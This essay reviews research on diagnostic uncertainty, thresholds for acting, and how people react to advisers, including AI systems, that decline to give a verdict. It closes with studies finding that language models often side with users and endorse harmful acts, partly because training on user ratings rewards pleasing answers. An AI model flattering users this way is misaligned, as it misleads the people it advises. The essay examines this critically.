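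The threshold varies widely between diseases. In the examples in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy. The threshold also varies between patients with the same disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that withholding treatment harms severely ill patients more, and that informed patients may weigh the risks differently from their doctors. Researchers haven't agreed on the best way to measure the threshold, so in practice doctors mostly judge it by intuition.

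The same reasoning covers decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the example of referring a patient to a higher level of care. The 2015 guideline on suspected cancer from NICE, England's health institute, generally recommends urgent referral once the chance of cancer reaches about 3 per cent. By the formula, this threshold implies that the benefit of referring someone who has cancer is about 32 times the harm of referring someone who doesn't. If an assistant advises the user in Case 2 to see a doctor but thinks cancer is unlikely, it should say so, because the user may otherwise take the advice as a diagnosis.

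*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how having a test available creates two thresholds instead of one. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the treatment threshold, it is likely enough to treat without a test. Testing makes sense between the two, where the result could change what the doctor does. When a disease is very unlikely, even a positive result may be a false alarm, and when it is nearly certain, a negative result may not change the doctor's mind.

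Clinicians also consider a test's own risks when deciding whether to order it. *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Cox, Hatfield and Fritz, 2024) describes a man of 30 with a sudden severe headache and a normal brain scan taken within three hours. The scan makes a small bleed in the brain unlikely. A lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from the spine, could make the doctor more certain that there is no bleed, but its risks probably outweigh that benefit. The doctor sends him home without knowing what caused the headache.

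For an assistant, asking the user a question is a test that takes little effort. "Have you seen any blood?" is worth asking in Case 2 because a "yes" would mean that the user shouldn't wait.

### Stopping too soon and looking too hard

Doctors get roughly 10 to 15 per cent of diagnoses wrong, according to typical estimates reported by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Mark Graber and colleagues analysed 100 such errors in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. The reviewers knew each diagnosis was wrong, which can make a missed alternative look more obvious than it was. They also examined only errors, so they couldn't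 tell how often doctors stop early and are right.

An experiment avoids the problem of hindsight. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. For example, one patient with cirrhosis of the liver had once had prostate cancer, which might lead a student to conclude wrongly that the cancer had returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, students averaged 0.27 without the misleading detail, 0.17 when it came at the end, and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. They spent less time on each word only when the detail came at the beginning, as if they had already made up their minds.

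The experimenters had told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which probably made the effect larger. The experimenters also suspect that knowledge protects against the effect, which could explain why students do badly here while experienced doctors rarely fail for lack of knowledge. The effect is still a good reason to be wary of how a question begins. A user in Case 2 might open with "My sister had exactly this and it was just stress." An assistant that lists other explanations before weighing that one is less likely to build its whole reply around stress.

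In overdiagnosis, the diagnosis is correct but the disease would never have harmed the patient. South Korean doctors began using ultrasound to screen healthy people for thyroid cancer. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reports that by 2011 they were diagnosing it at 15 times the 1993 rate, yet deaths from it had hardly changed. Many people had thyroid surgery for a tumour that would probably never have harmed them.

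Uncertainty pushes doctors towards this kind of harm. Zafar and colleagues interviewed 30 American primary care providers about unexpected findings on scans, and some felt compelled to order costly follow-up for findings of little importance, even though more information would not have helped those patients. If the user in Case 2 asks whether to pay for a full-body scan "just to be sure", the assistant should warn them that such scans often find harmless abnormalities, each of which can lead to more tests.

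### The harm of waiting

Waiting can also kill. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna et al., 2020) pooled studies of seven cancers and found that each four-week delay before surgery was associated with a 6 to 8 per cent higher risk of death. Those delays came after diagnosis, and sicker patients may wait for different reasons from healthier ones. The figure therefore doesn't show exactly how much harm a month of watchful waiting does, but a doctor can't assume that it does none.

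Studies of late diagnoses suggest that what the doctor says at the start of the wait matters too. Black and colleagues interviewed 27 British patients who learned that they had cancer after going to an emergency department. GPs had earlier told many of them that their symptoms had a harmless cause, without mentioning any alternatives. Some then reinterpreted new symptoms to fit that explanation and put off going back. Fear of cancer and of embarrassing tests gave them more reason to keep believing it. In Australia, Bhasale and colleagues collected 142 reports of diagnostic incidents from GPs. In one, a patient's appendicitis went undetected for longer because the doctor had called it gastroenteritis without making clear that this was provisional.

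These studies show how reassurance can fail, but because they began with diagnoses that had gone wrong, they can't show how many patients received the same reassurance and got better. A doctor who decides to wait can say "It's gastroenteritis" or "It's probably gastroenteritis, but early appendicitis can look like this, so come back tonight if the pain gets worse". The wait is just as long either way, but only a patient who hears the second knows that worse pain is a reason to return.

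Someone who has cancer loses time by waiting, even if the advice to wait was careful, so the wait should be shorter when the danger is greater. Suppose the user in Case 2 is 62 and has had blood in their stools for a month. The assistant still couldn't tell whether it was cancer, but suggesting another week's wait would be dangerous. It should tell the user to contact a doctor now.

### A formal "we don't know"

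Genetic laboratories have an official category for "we don't know". A test may find a variant, or change in a gene, whose effect nobody has established. Under a 2015 standard from two American professional bodies, laboratories sort variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90 per cent certain. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* reports that the committee admitted this figure was arbitrary, but thought it was high enough that doctors could act on it and laboratories would later downgrade few results.

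A variant of uncertain significance, or VUS, is a genetic variant with a 10 to 90 per cent probability of causing disease. *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity* gives the rule that a VUS result has no clinical consequences and that doctors don't test relatives for the variant. Suppose a woman has a VUS in BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. She shouldn't have her breasts removed on the basis of that result. Her doctors can still offer her extra scans if many of her relatives have had breast cancer, because family history is separate evidence of risk.

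This rule is much stricter than the treatment threshold, which can justify action at 10 per cent. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a threshold of 90 per cent is right when the harm of acting on a harmless variant is nine times the benefit of acting on a dangerous one. That may be reasonable for irreversible surgery but seems too cautious for an extra scan. However, a single rule is easier to use because laboratories and doctors can apply it without estimating harms and benefits for every patient.

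People don't always follow it. Welsh and colleagues found that cancer-free patients with a VUS in BRCA1 or BRCA2 were more likely to have surgery than patients without one, although many of the variants later proved benign. *Reclassification of VUS in BRCA1 and BRCA2* also cites a more recent analysis that found no significant number of patients receiving inappropriate treatment. It isn't clear how common the mistake is, but someone could easily hear "uncertain" as "probably bad". An assistant that declines to give a verdict in Case 1 runs the same risk, and can reduce it by adding, "My not knowing isn't a sign that your partner is manipulative."

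Laboratories revise these results as evidence comes in. *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene* cites estimates that between 3.6 and 12.4 per cent of variants in hereditary cancer genes will change class. *Variant curation and interpretation in hereditary cancer genes* reports a rate of 16 per cent, or 95 of 601 variants, in a Latin American cancer programme. Most of those 95 had started as variants of uncertain significance, and of these, 91 per cent moved towards benign and 9 per cent towards pathogenic. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, a study of people at risk of breast cancer, the change took about three years on average.

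Definite results change too. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* reports on 1,425 variants in patients tested for inherited heart conditions. When researchers reassessed them, the number of variants of uncertain significance (VUS) fell from 1,136 to 925, but the number classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic also fell, from 289 to 158. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* reports that 71 per cent of the variants classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for inherited heart rhythm disorders in 2010 had become VUS by 2020. It would have been better to tell many of the families who received those results that the meaning of the variant was unknown.

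The category of variants of uncertain significance (VUS) is so wide that some laboratories divide it by the strength of the evidence, as CAP Today's *Rates of reclassification when subclassifying VUS by evidence level* (2025) describes. A variant with close to a 90 per cent chance of being pathogenic deserves more attention than one with close to a 10 per cent chance, even if neither justifies surgery.

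### How often do doctors say "I don't know"?

Doctors seldom tell a worried patient "I don't know" in those words. Ronald Epstein and colleagues sent actors to 100 American primary care doctors and secretly recorded the visits. The actors described chest pain, which in one of the two scripts had no clear cause, and expressed worry a total of 613 times that it was "something serious". *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*, a US agency's summary, reports that the doctors acknowledged the concern 40 per cent of the time, asked further medical questions 17 per cent and offered reassurance 10 per cent. Statements such as "I don't know" were the least common response.

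Cox and colleagues interviewed 36 English hospital doctors, who were only a little more open. Each read the same four cases and said what they would tell a typical patient. For unexplained chest pain, 36 per cent would admit that they couldn't explain it, and for the man with the headache, only 25 per cent would. Similar proportions would suggest a harmless cause, such as a muscle strain or a migraine, with little evidence for it.

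One of their cases is close to Case 2. A man of 40 has had stomach pain and diarrhoea on and off for three years, his tests are normal, and irritable bowel syndrome is the most likely cause. Half of the doctors presented it as a definite diagnosis. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* (2024), the same researchers report that 17 of the 36 told the patient when to seek further help, and that only one of the 17 acknowledged that the diagnosis might be wrong. The sample was small and the doctors were role-playing, but they all had the same facts, so differences between patients can't explain why some were more open than others.

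In other studies, doctors seem more candid. In *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000), doctors expressed some uncertainty in 71 per cent of 216 recorded visits. In *Saying "I Don't Know"* (2021), Menichetti, Gerwing and colleagues counted 82 uses of the Italian phrase in 20 fertility consultations. The different counts are compatible, because a doctor who says "It's most likely a virus" has expressed uncertainty without admitting ignorance. The fertility doctors were also often talking about costs or timing, and they work in a field where people expect gaps in knowledge.

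The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. Hospital doctors in one study had several reasons for holding back. Most thought that naming an unlikely but serious disease would frighten patients. Some feared looking incompetent, overwhelming patients with jargon or prompting demands for needless tests. Most had never been formally taught how to discuss diagnostic uncertainty. GPs in another study blamed short appointments and patients who want "black and white answers".

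A few of their colleagues also wanted to calm patients, but concluded that they should mention cancer. They pointed out that many patients already fear it, and that a doctor who never mentions it may seem not to have considered it. One also named cancer so that patients would chase their test results if the hospital lost them. The disagreement is partly about how patients react, which should be studied rather than left to each doctor's instinct.

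An assistant has fewer excuses than a doctor, because it has no queue in the waiting room and can explain a medical term as often as the user asks. The concern about needless tests still applies, perhaps more than it does to a doctor, because an assistant can send millions of people to clinics with no burden on itself. If it ends every answer about a headache or a rash with "see a doctor", users will learn to skip that line, including the user who has had blood in their stools for a month.

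## How do people react to an answer with no verdict?

Doctors who avoid saying "I don't know" often expect patients to take it badly. Researchers have tested that expectation on patients, on people who receive other kinds of advice and, more recently, on users of AI. The results are hard to interpret, because someone who gets no verdict often gets no explanation or plan either. If the user in Case 2 hears only "I can't tell whether this is cancer" and leaves unhappy, it may be because nobody told them why the question is open or what to do about it, rather than because they got no verdict. An assistant that can't honestly give a verdict can still give a reason and a next step, so it matters which of the three people miss when they don't get it.

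### Patients who leave without a diagnosis

Rosendal, Carlsen and Rask (2016), in *Symptoms as the main problem*, surveyed Danish patients about two weeks after they saw their GP. For one working day, each of 377 GPs recorded every patient's main problem as either a specific diagnosis or a symptom. Of the 2,286 patients who returned the questionnaire, 796 had "symptoms only".

| Patients who were | Symptoms only | Specific diagnosis |
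|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with at least one of the four aspects below | 50% | 44% |
| Dissatisfied with the GP's explanations | 35.9% | 28.6% |
| Dissatisfied with the examination | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| Dissatisfied with the time they had | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| Dissatisfied with the GP's thoroughness | 33.0% | 30.4% |
| Left with unmet expectations | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Worried that something was seriously wrong | 20.1% | 16.7% |

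After the researchers adjusted for age, education, health and worry, patients without a diagnosis had 1.4 times the odds of being dissatisfied with the GP's explanations, and 1.3 times the odds of being dissatisfied with the examination, compared with patients who had one. The gaps in dissatisfaction with time and thoroughness were small enough to be due to chance.

The 50 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers counted only "very good" and "excellent" ratings as satisfied and treated "good" as dissatisfied. The question about worry covered the previous four weeks, roughly half of which came before the visit, so some patients may have gone to the doctor because they were already worried. Only 54 per cent of the patients replied. Those who didn't were younger and less educated on average, and the researchers think their absence made the gaps look smaller.

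The survey can't establish that patients without a diagnosis mainly lack a good explanation, because its question about explanations covered the purpose of tests and treatments, not why there was no diagnosis. The GPs also recorded what they thought rather than what they told the patient, so some people in the "symptoms only" group may have gone home with a confident label such as "muscle strain".

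A diagnosis didn't always satisfy people either. In both groups, patients were more often dissatisfied with the examination when the GP expected to find no disease. Perhaps GPs examine such patients less, or the patients can't see why the doctor is so relaxed. Among the worried patients who had symptoms only, nearly half had a GP who didn't suspect disease at all. Some of those GPs might have been able to relieve the worry without a diagnosis if they had known what the patient feared.

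Surveys cannot easily separate a diagnosis from an explanation because patients tend to get both or neither. In *Something Else Going On?*, researchers asked children with chronic pain and their parents about each. Reports of a clear label and of a clear explanation overlapped by 88 per cent among the children and 80 per cent among the parents. Nearly half of the children and 37 per cent of the parents believed doctors had not yet found what was really wrong.

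Interviews give a better idea of what it is like to be left without a plan. *Satisfaction is not all* describes patients who were waiting for further tests or treatment, didn't know what to expect, and felt confused. They were some of the worst-off patients, but a Danish-style questionnaire would have missed them because they expressed neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction with the consultation. By contrast, a woman of 33 who had been in pain for four and a half years asked a doctor whether she had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The doctor said yes, and she replied, "thank you, then I know". A diagnosis can be welcome even when it is bad news, because it confirms what the person has been going through.

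### Trials that withheld the diagnosis

In a trial, unlike a survey, researchers can choose at random who gets a diagnosis. A British GP named Thomas ran such a trial, published as *General practice consultations* (1987), with 200 patients who had symptoms but no abnormal physical signs and no definite diagnosis. He gave half of them a firm diagnosis and said they would be better in a few days. He told the others, "I cannot be certain what is the matter with you." Two weeks later, 64 per cent of the first group had recovered, compared with 39 per cent of the second, and the first group was also more satisfied.

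Thomas had no definite diagnosis for any of these patients, yet those who heard one apparently did better. This is awkward for anyone who thinks advisers should admit uncertainty, but the groups differed in more than the diagnosis. *When no diagnostic label is applied* points out that the positive consultation also included a promise of recovery, so nobody can tell which of the two helped. The negative consultation was also unusually bleak. According to the researcher Jeremy Howick, Thomas followed his admission of uncertainty with "and therefore I will give you no treatment" or with a warning that the treatment might not work. Thomas also knew which kind of consultation he was giving and may have been warmer in one than in the other.

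Half of each group received a vitamin pill as a placebo. The pill made no difference to satisfaction and hardly any to recovery (53 per cent with it, 50 per cent without). So having something to take did not make up for a discouraging consultation, although half of those who took the pill had just been told by their doctor that it might not work.

Knipschild and Arntz (2005), in *Pain patients in a randomized trial did not show a significant effect*, repeated the trial with one change. GPs told all 128 patients that they probably had no serious disease. The GPs then gave half of the patients a clear diagnosis and told them they would soon be better. The other half heard that their GP didn't know exactly what was wrong and that they should come back if necessary. The two groups recovered at almost the same rate, with a hazard ratio of 0.97 (1 would mean no difference).

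The uncertainty range for that figure is 0.69 to 1.41, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The GPs followed the protocol exactly for only 78 patients, but the result for them was much the same. Knipschild and Arntz suggest that people with symptoms mainly want to know that they have nothing serious, and often miss whatever else the doctor says. That would explain why Thomas's uncertain patients, who got no such reassurance from him, did worse. But the second trial measured how long the illness lasted, and people can recover equally fast while feeling very differently about their doctor.

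Later evidence on encouraging words is weak too. *Positive messages may reduce patient pain* pooled 12 randomised trials and found a small average reduction in pain (0.31 standard deviations). The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the trials with a high risk of bias.

This suggests that a user with an unexplained symptom may be able to do without a name for it if an assistant can tell them it is probably harmless. An assistant can say that to the user in Case 2 who has had two weeks of loose stools and no warning signs, but not to the user who has had blood in their stools for a month. Neither trial shows how someone in the second situation would react to "I don't know".

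### Saying "I'm not sure" and listing the possibilities

Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, compared three ways a doctor might express uncertainty about a diagnosis. They asked 71 parents to imagine that their child had had stomach pain for three weeks. One group read about a doctor who said outright that the cause was uncertain. The other two groups read about a doctor who conveyed uncertainty indirectly, in one case by listing several possible diseases and in the other by naming the most likely one. Parents who read the outright admission thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Parents responded about equally well to the two indirect versions.

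The experiment was small, with about 24 parents in each group, and nearly nine in ten of the parents were women. The indirect versions may also have done better because they told parents something about the child, such as that the pain could come from any of several diseases, while "not sure" on its own gives them nothing to think about. Naming the most likely disease is closer to hedging. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for listing the possibilities than for avoiding the words "I'm not sure".

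Other studies disagree about whether the words themselves do harm. Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, searched for research on what primary care doctors say when they are uncertain, and found 19 studies that met their criteria. The patients' reactions were mixed:

- Ogden and colleagues gave matching questionnaires to 66 British GPs and 550 patients. Patients associated "I don't know" with less confidence in the doctor, and took a worse view of such statements than the GPs did. They didn't mind a doctor looking something up or saying "I need to find out more", and some saw it as a good sign.
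- Epstein and colleagues, in their study with actors, also surveyed 4,746 patients. Doctors who openly admitted uncertainty to the actors did not get lower ratings for trust or satisfaction.
- Gordon and colleagues recorded visits to an American veterans' clinic. Open uncertainty went with *higher* satisfaction, but only when the doctor was also positive, gave information and treated the patient as a partner.
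- Stortenbeker and colleagues found no link between words such as "maybe" and "probably" and patients' anxiety, in 82 Dutch consultations.
- Cousin and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered satisfaction only when a male patient heard it from a female doctor.

The experiment and the questionnaire, where people judged statements, show a penalty for "I don't know", but the studies of real doctors mostly don't. Real patients may react differently because they hear the admission as one sentence in a conversation with someone who examines them, answers their questions and arranges a test. Doctors may also choose to admit uncertainty to patients who can handle it. Gordon's result fits both explanations, since the satisfied patients had wanted more information and had got it.

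Cousin's result shows that people also judge the speaker. The same words lowered patients' satisfaction with some doctors but not with others, so patients may not accept a phrase from a chatbot as readily as they would from a doctor.

In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor discussed what else the symptoms might be and what the tests could not rule out in one video but not the other. The researchers estimate that 64 per cent of people would prefer the more open doctor (margin of error 55 to 73 per cent). The open version raised worry by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction, trust and the doctor's perceived competence were all slightly higher, but these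 differences could be due to chance.

Some people found the open version more worrying and still preferred it. Others found it reassuring, because they would have looked up their symptoms at home anyway and wondered whether the doctor had thought of cancer. Those who preferred the other video gave almost the opposite reasons. One complained that the doctor kept switching between saying there was nothing to worry about and saying there might be. People's scores on a questionnaire about how well they tolerate uncertainty did not predict which video they preferred.

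These results are encouraging for an assistant that mentions cancer in Case 2, but the answer in both videos was already fairly reassuring. The doctor had examined the patient, seen normal results and judged a serious cause unlikely, and participants were choosing how much doubt to hear about on top of that. Most participants were also over 50 and had a degree.

Uncertain genetic results are a clearer example of an answer with no verdict. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* cites observations that people in genetic counselling could take an active part in dealing with an uncertain diagnosis. This is encouraging, but these people had a counsellor to explain the result. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from these observations how they would have reacted to reading a laboratory report alone.

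### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Patients may dislike hearing "I'm not sure" from a doctor because they dislike uncertainty, or because it makes the doctor sound incompetent. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tried to separate these two explanations in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

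As in earlier research, participants preferred confident advisers to those who were "not sure". But they did not object to advice that was itself uncertain. An adviser who gave a probability or a range, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another, did at least as well as one who presented the outcome as certain. When participants had to choose, more of them picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

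Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people act on uncertain advice. Participants could use an adviser's forecast or keep their own. In all but one of the studies, they used the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, which is a range likely to contain the true figure. In some of the studies, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

An adviser can therefore be firm about how uncertain a question is. In Case 3, the assistant could say "I'm not sure whether it works" or, if that is what the trials found, "The trials conflict, and the larger ones found less benefit." Both replies leave the question open, but only the second shows that the assistant has looked into it. Such firmness is honest when the evidence itself is uncertain. If the assistant is unsure only because it hasn't found the trials, it should say so, even if that makes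 it look less competent.

All of Gaertig and Simmons's advisers gave advice about what would happen, though. Even a range or a probability helps someone make a forecast. The experiments don't show how people would rate an adviser who declined to forecast at all, which is closer to what an assistant does in Case 1.

People also differ in how they read confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things over saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt. Advisers whose confidence varied from one forecast to another also seemed more expert. An assistant that is firm about some questions and doubtful about others might therefore seem more expert, at least to users who tend to think things over.

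### All the facts but no recommendation

Some advisers explain everything they know and then leave the choice to the other person. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments on this approach, with 3,867 participants. In the first, 196 people imagined choosing between two medical procedures. The doctor always explained that the procedures had different risks and that either could turn out well. The doctor then recommended one procedure to half of the participants and told the others that the choice was theirs.

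People who got no recommendation rated the doctor 4.04 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who got one gave a rating of 4.58. The competence ratings were 4.68 and 5.08, respectively. People who got no recommendation were also less willing to return to the doctor or recommend them to others, and they didn't see the doctor as any more ethical for leaving them the choice.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned recommendations at random, so a recommendation was no evidence of which procedure was better. People still preferred to get a recommendation. A second experiment found much the same for retirement plans and for an important presentation at work, except that people judged an adviser at work no less competent for leaving the choice open. In a third, about two-thirds of the people who saw both kinds of doctor side by side chose the one who gave a recommendation.

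Doctors didn't predict this reaction. When the researchers asked 127 of them which approach would make a better impression on patients, they split about evenly.

These experiments come closer than the others to isolating the effect of a missing verdict, because everyone got the same facts about the options. They suggest that a good explanation doesn't fully make up for the lack of a verdict. Kassirer and colleagues think that people who get no recommendation wonder why, and conclude that the adviser either doesn't know enough or is holding something back. If so, giving the reason should help. An assistant in Case 1 could say, "I'm not keeping an opinion from you. I've heard one side of a few quarrels, and that isn't enough to tell you to leave."

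People preferred a recommendation only when they found the decision difficult, as most users asking "Should I leave?" presumably do. But advice to leave a partner differs from advice on which of two procedures to choose when both could turn out well. All the participants in the first experiment were also imagining the decision, so they had nothing to lose by following bad advice. The researchers describe another form of recommendation, in which the doctor admits that no choice is objectively correct and adds, "if I were you, I would choose Treatment A", which resembles a labelled best guess.

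### When the adviser is an AI system

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared correct answers, wrong answers and no answer within the same session. Each of the 599 American adults in the study read 18 questions about topics such as health, law and finance, and replies that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated in advance. About half of the answers were correct and half were wrong. One group got an answer every time. In the other groups, the AI replied "I'm unable to answer that question" to either two or four of the 18 questions. Some of these groups also saw a short reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

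Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with wrong ones, and least with no answer. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, so they weren't simply fooled. They still liked a wrong answer better than none, by roughly one and a half points. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether the AI was right to answer, as it is when users prefer verdicts that agree with them.

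A reason helped, but only when the AI seldom failed to answer:

| Average satisfaction with getting no answer (1 to 5) | No reason given | Short reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 questions unanswered | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 questions unanswered | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the first row closes about a third of the gap between a bare non-answer and the average answer. The improvement in the second row could be due to chance. Perhaps people find the same excuse less convincing when they hear it four times. The researchers used only two stock reasons, and neither mentioned what information was missing or which sources disagreed. An assistant that gives a different and specific reason each time might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

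Surprisingly, participants' overall ratings of the AI, which covered trust, competence, usefulness and willingness to use it again, were about the same whether it answered every question or left some unanswered. Participants also didn't find its answers more accurate when it had shown that it would sometimes decline to give one. This result is less hopeful than Palmeira and Heath's finding about advisers whose confidence varies. Users who see an assistant decline may need to be told that it answers only when it has good grounds.

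Nahar and colleagues call these replies refusals, although the only reason the AI ever gave was a lack of clear evidence. They also chose questions that have known answers, so participants could reasonably expect an answer and might have been right to be annoyed when they didn't get one. Nobody knows whether people are as dissatisfied when the question is like Case 1, where they can see that the assistant has heard only one side. The participants also risked nothing by accepting a wrong answer, unlike someone deciding whether to see a doctor.

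Earlier studies of AI refusals, which Nahar and colleagues review, found similar reactions. Wester and colleagues found that brief refusals particularly frustrated people, who reacted better when the reply gave more information or directed them elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred a refusal with an explanation to one without, but preferred getting what they had asked for to either. In both studies the AI was turning down a request, so people may have been reacting to a feeling that it disapproved of them. They shouldn't get that feeling when an assistant merely lacks evidence.

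Nahar's team also measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for a definite answer and dislike of ambiguity. People who score high agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Surprisingly, the gap in satisfaction between an answer and no answer was almost identical for high and low scorers. But high scorers gave a better overall rating to the system that always answered, by 0.41 points out of five.

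High scorers were also slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If an assistant gave more verdicts to the people who most want them, those people would be slightly less likely than others to notice a mistake. Offering these users a fuller explanation and a clearer next step would be safer.

### Guesses that people discount

An assistant can also give an answer and say that it is unsure. Kim and colleagues (2024), whose work Nahar and colleagues cite, found that people were less confident in an AI's answer, and relied on it less, when it began with "I'm not sure, but...". Another experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), shows how much the exact wording matters:

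| How the AI introduced its answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

These figures are rough, because they are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. But the pattern is clear enough. People treated "I'm not sure, maybe it's" almost as if the AI had given no answer, and they relied on an answer that didn't mention confidence more often than on one introduced by "pretty sure".

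People do seem to notice when an answer is labelled as a best guess, which is one point in favour of giving labelled guesses, but they may discount the guess too much. If an assistant's guesses are right 60 per cent of the time and only 4 per cent of people use them, most of the information is wasted. The experiment also measured reliance only as people read the answer, so it doesn't show whether they would still remember the "maybe" a week later.

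Giving a baseless verdict may do more damage than disappointing the user. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Some participants without AI said they didn't know, but hardly any with AI did, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Those with AI answered more questions but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still said they didn't know far less often than people without AI.

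The researchers chose questions that would make the AI fail, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show what happens in ordinary use. The loss of doubt is more worrying, because someone in Case 1 who starts out undecided about their partner could leave the chat with a firm opinion that the assistant supplied. The experiment doesn't show whether an assistant's own "I can't tell" would help people stay undecided.

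### Separating the verdict from the explanation and the plan

No single experiment here varied the verdict, the explanation and the plan one at a time. Each changed a different part of the reply.

| Comparison | What one group lacked | What both groups had |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A diagnosis and a promise of recovery | A visit to the same doctor |
| Knipschild and Arntz | A diagnosis and a promise of recovery | Reassurance that serious disease was unlikely |
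| Kassirer and colleagues | A recommendation | The same facts about the options |
| Nahar and colleagues, reason against no reason | A reason for not answering | No answer and no next step |

The results in the table suggest that people mind the missing verdict itself, at least when they face a hard choice and think the adviser could have helped them make it. Kassirer's participants had the facts and still wanted a recommendation. But going without one lowered their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a far smaller effect than the dissatisfaction of people who were told only "I'm unable to answer that question". Although the scales and situations differ too much for an exact comparison, it is reasonable to think that much of the dissatisfaction with a bare "I don't know" comes from everything else the answer leaves out.

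There is fairly good evidence that giving a reason helps, although a stock phrase soon stops working. Guidelines often recommend giving a next step, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it helps. Ogden's patients liked a doctor who went to find out more, and Wester's participants liked being directed elsewhere, but neither study compared replies that differed only in whether they included a next step.

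An experiment on Case 2 could do this. Researchers could write eight replies to the same question, one for each combination of including or omitting a verdict, a specific reason and a next step. Each reply would go to a different group of people with a real symptom that nobody can diagnose from a chat. The researchers would have to leave out any false reassurance that might stop someone from seeing a doctor, which limits the verdicts they could test. They could then ask how satisfied and worried people were and, a few weeks later, find out who had seen a doctor. Cox and colleagues asked their participants only whether they *would* return if the symptoms got worse. Nearly everyone who watches a video can say yes to that, even if they would put off the appointment in real life.

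## Does a satisfied user mean a good answer?

Nahar's participants preferred a wrong answer to none, so an assistant built only to please people would hardly ever decline to give a verdict. This matters because companies train their models on users' ratings. Ratings are an imperfect guide to whether an answer helped, because people also like answers for other reasons. People who ask about their own quarrels like to hear that they are right, and an assistant can tell them so without knowing anything about the other person.

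### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 language models endorsed a user's actions. They gave each model 3,027 requests for general advice, more than 6,000 statements that mentioned a harmful act (such as faking a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were wrong in a conflict. The researchers chose posts where the top comment said the poster was wrong.

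In the version published in *Science* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that the models judged the writer not to be at fault in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. When the models took a clear position on a harmful act, they endorsed it 47 per cent of the time. When giving general advice, they endorsed the user's action 48 per cent more often than human advisers did.

These figures show which way the models lean when they judge, but not how often they take sides when they could decline. On the Reddit posts, the researchers told each model to output only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's codes for guilty and not guilty, so no model could reply that it had heard only one side. On the other questions, they counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, because much of the advice contained no explicit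 judgement.

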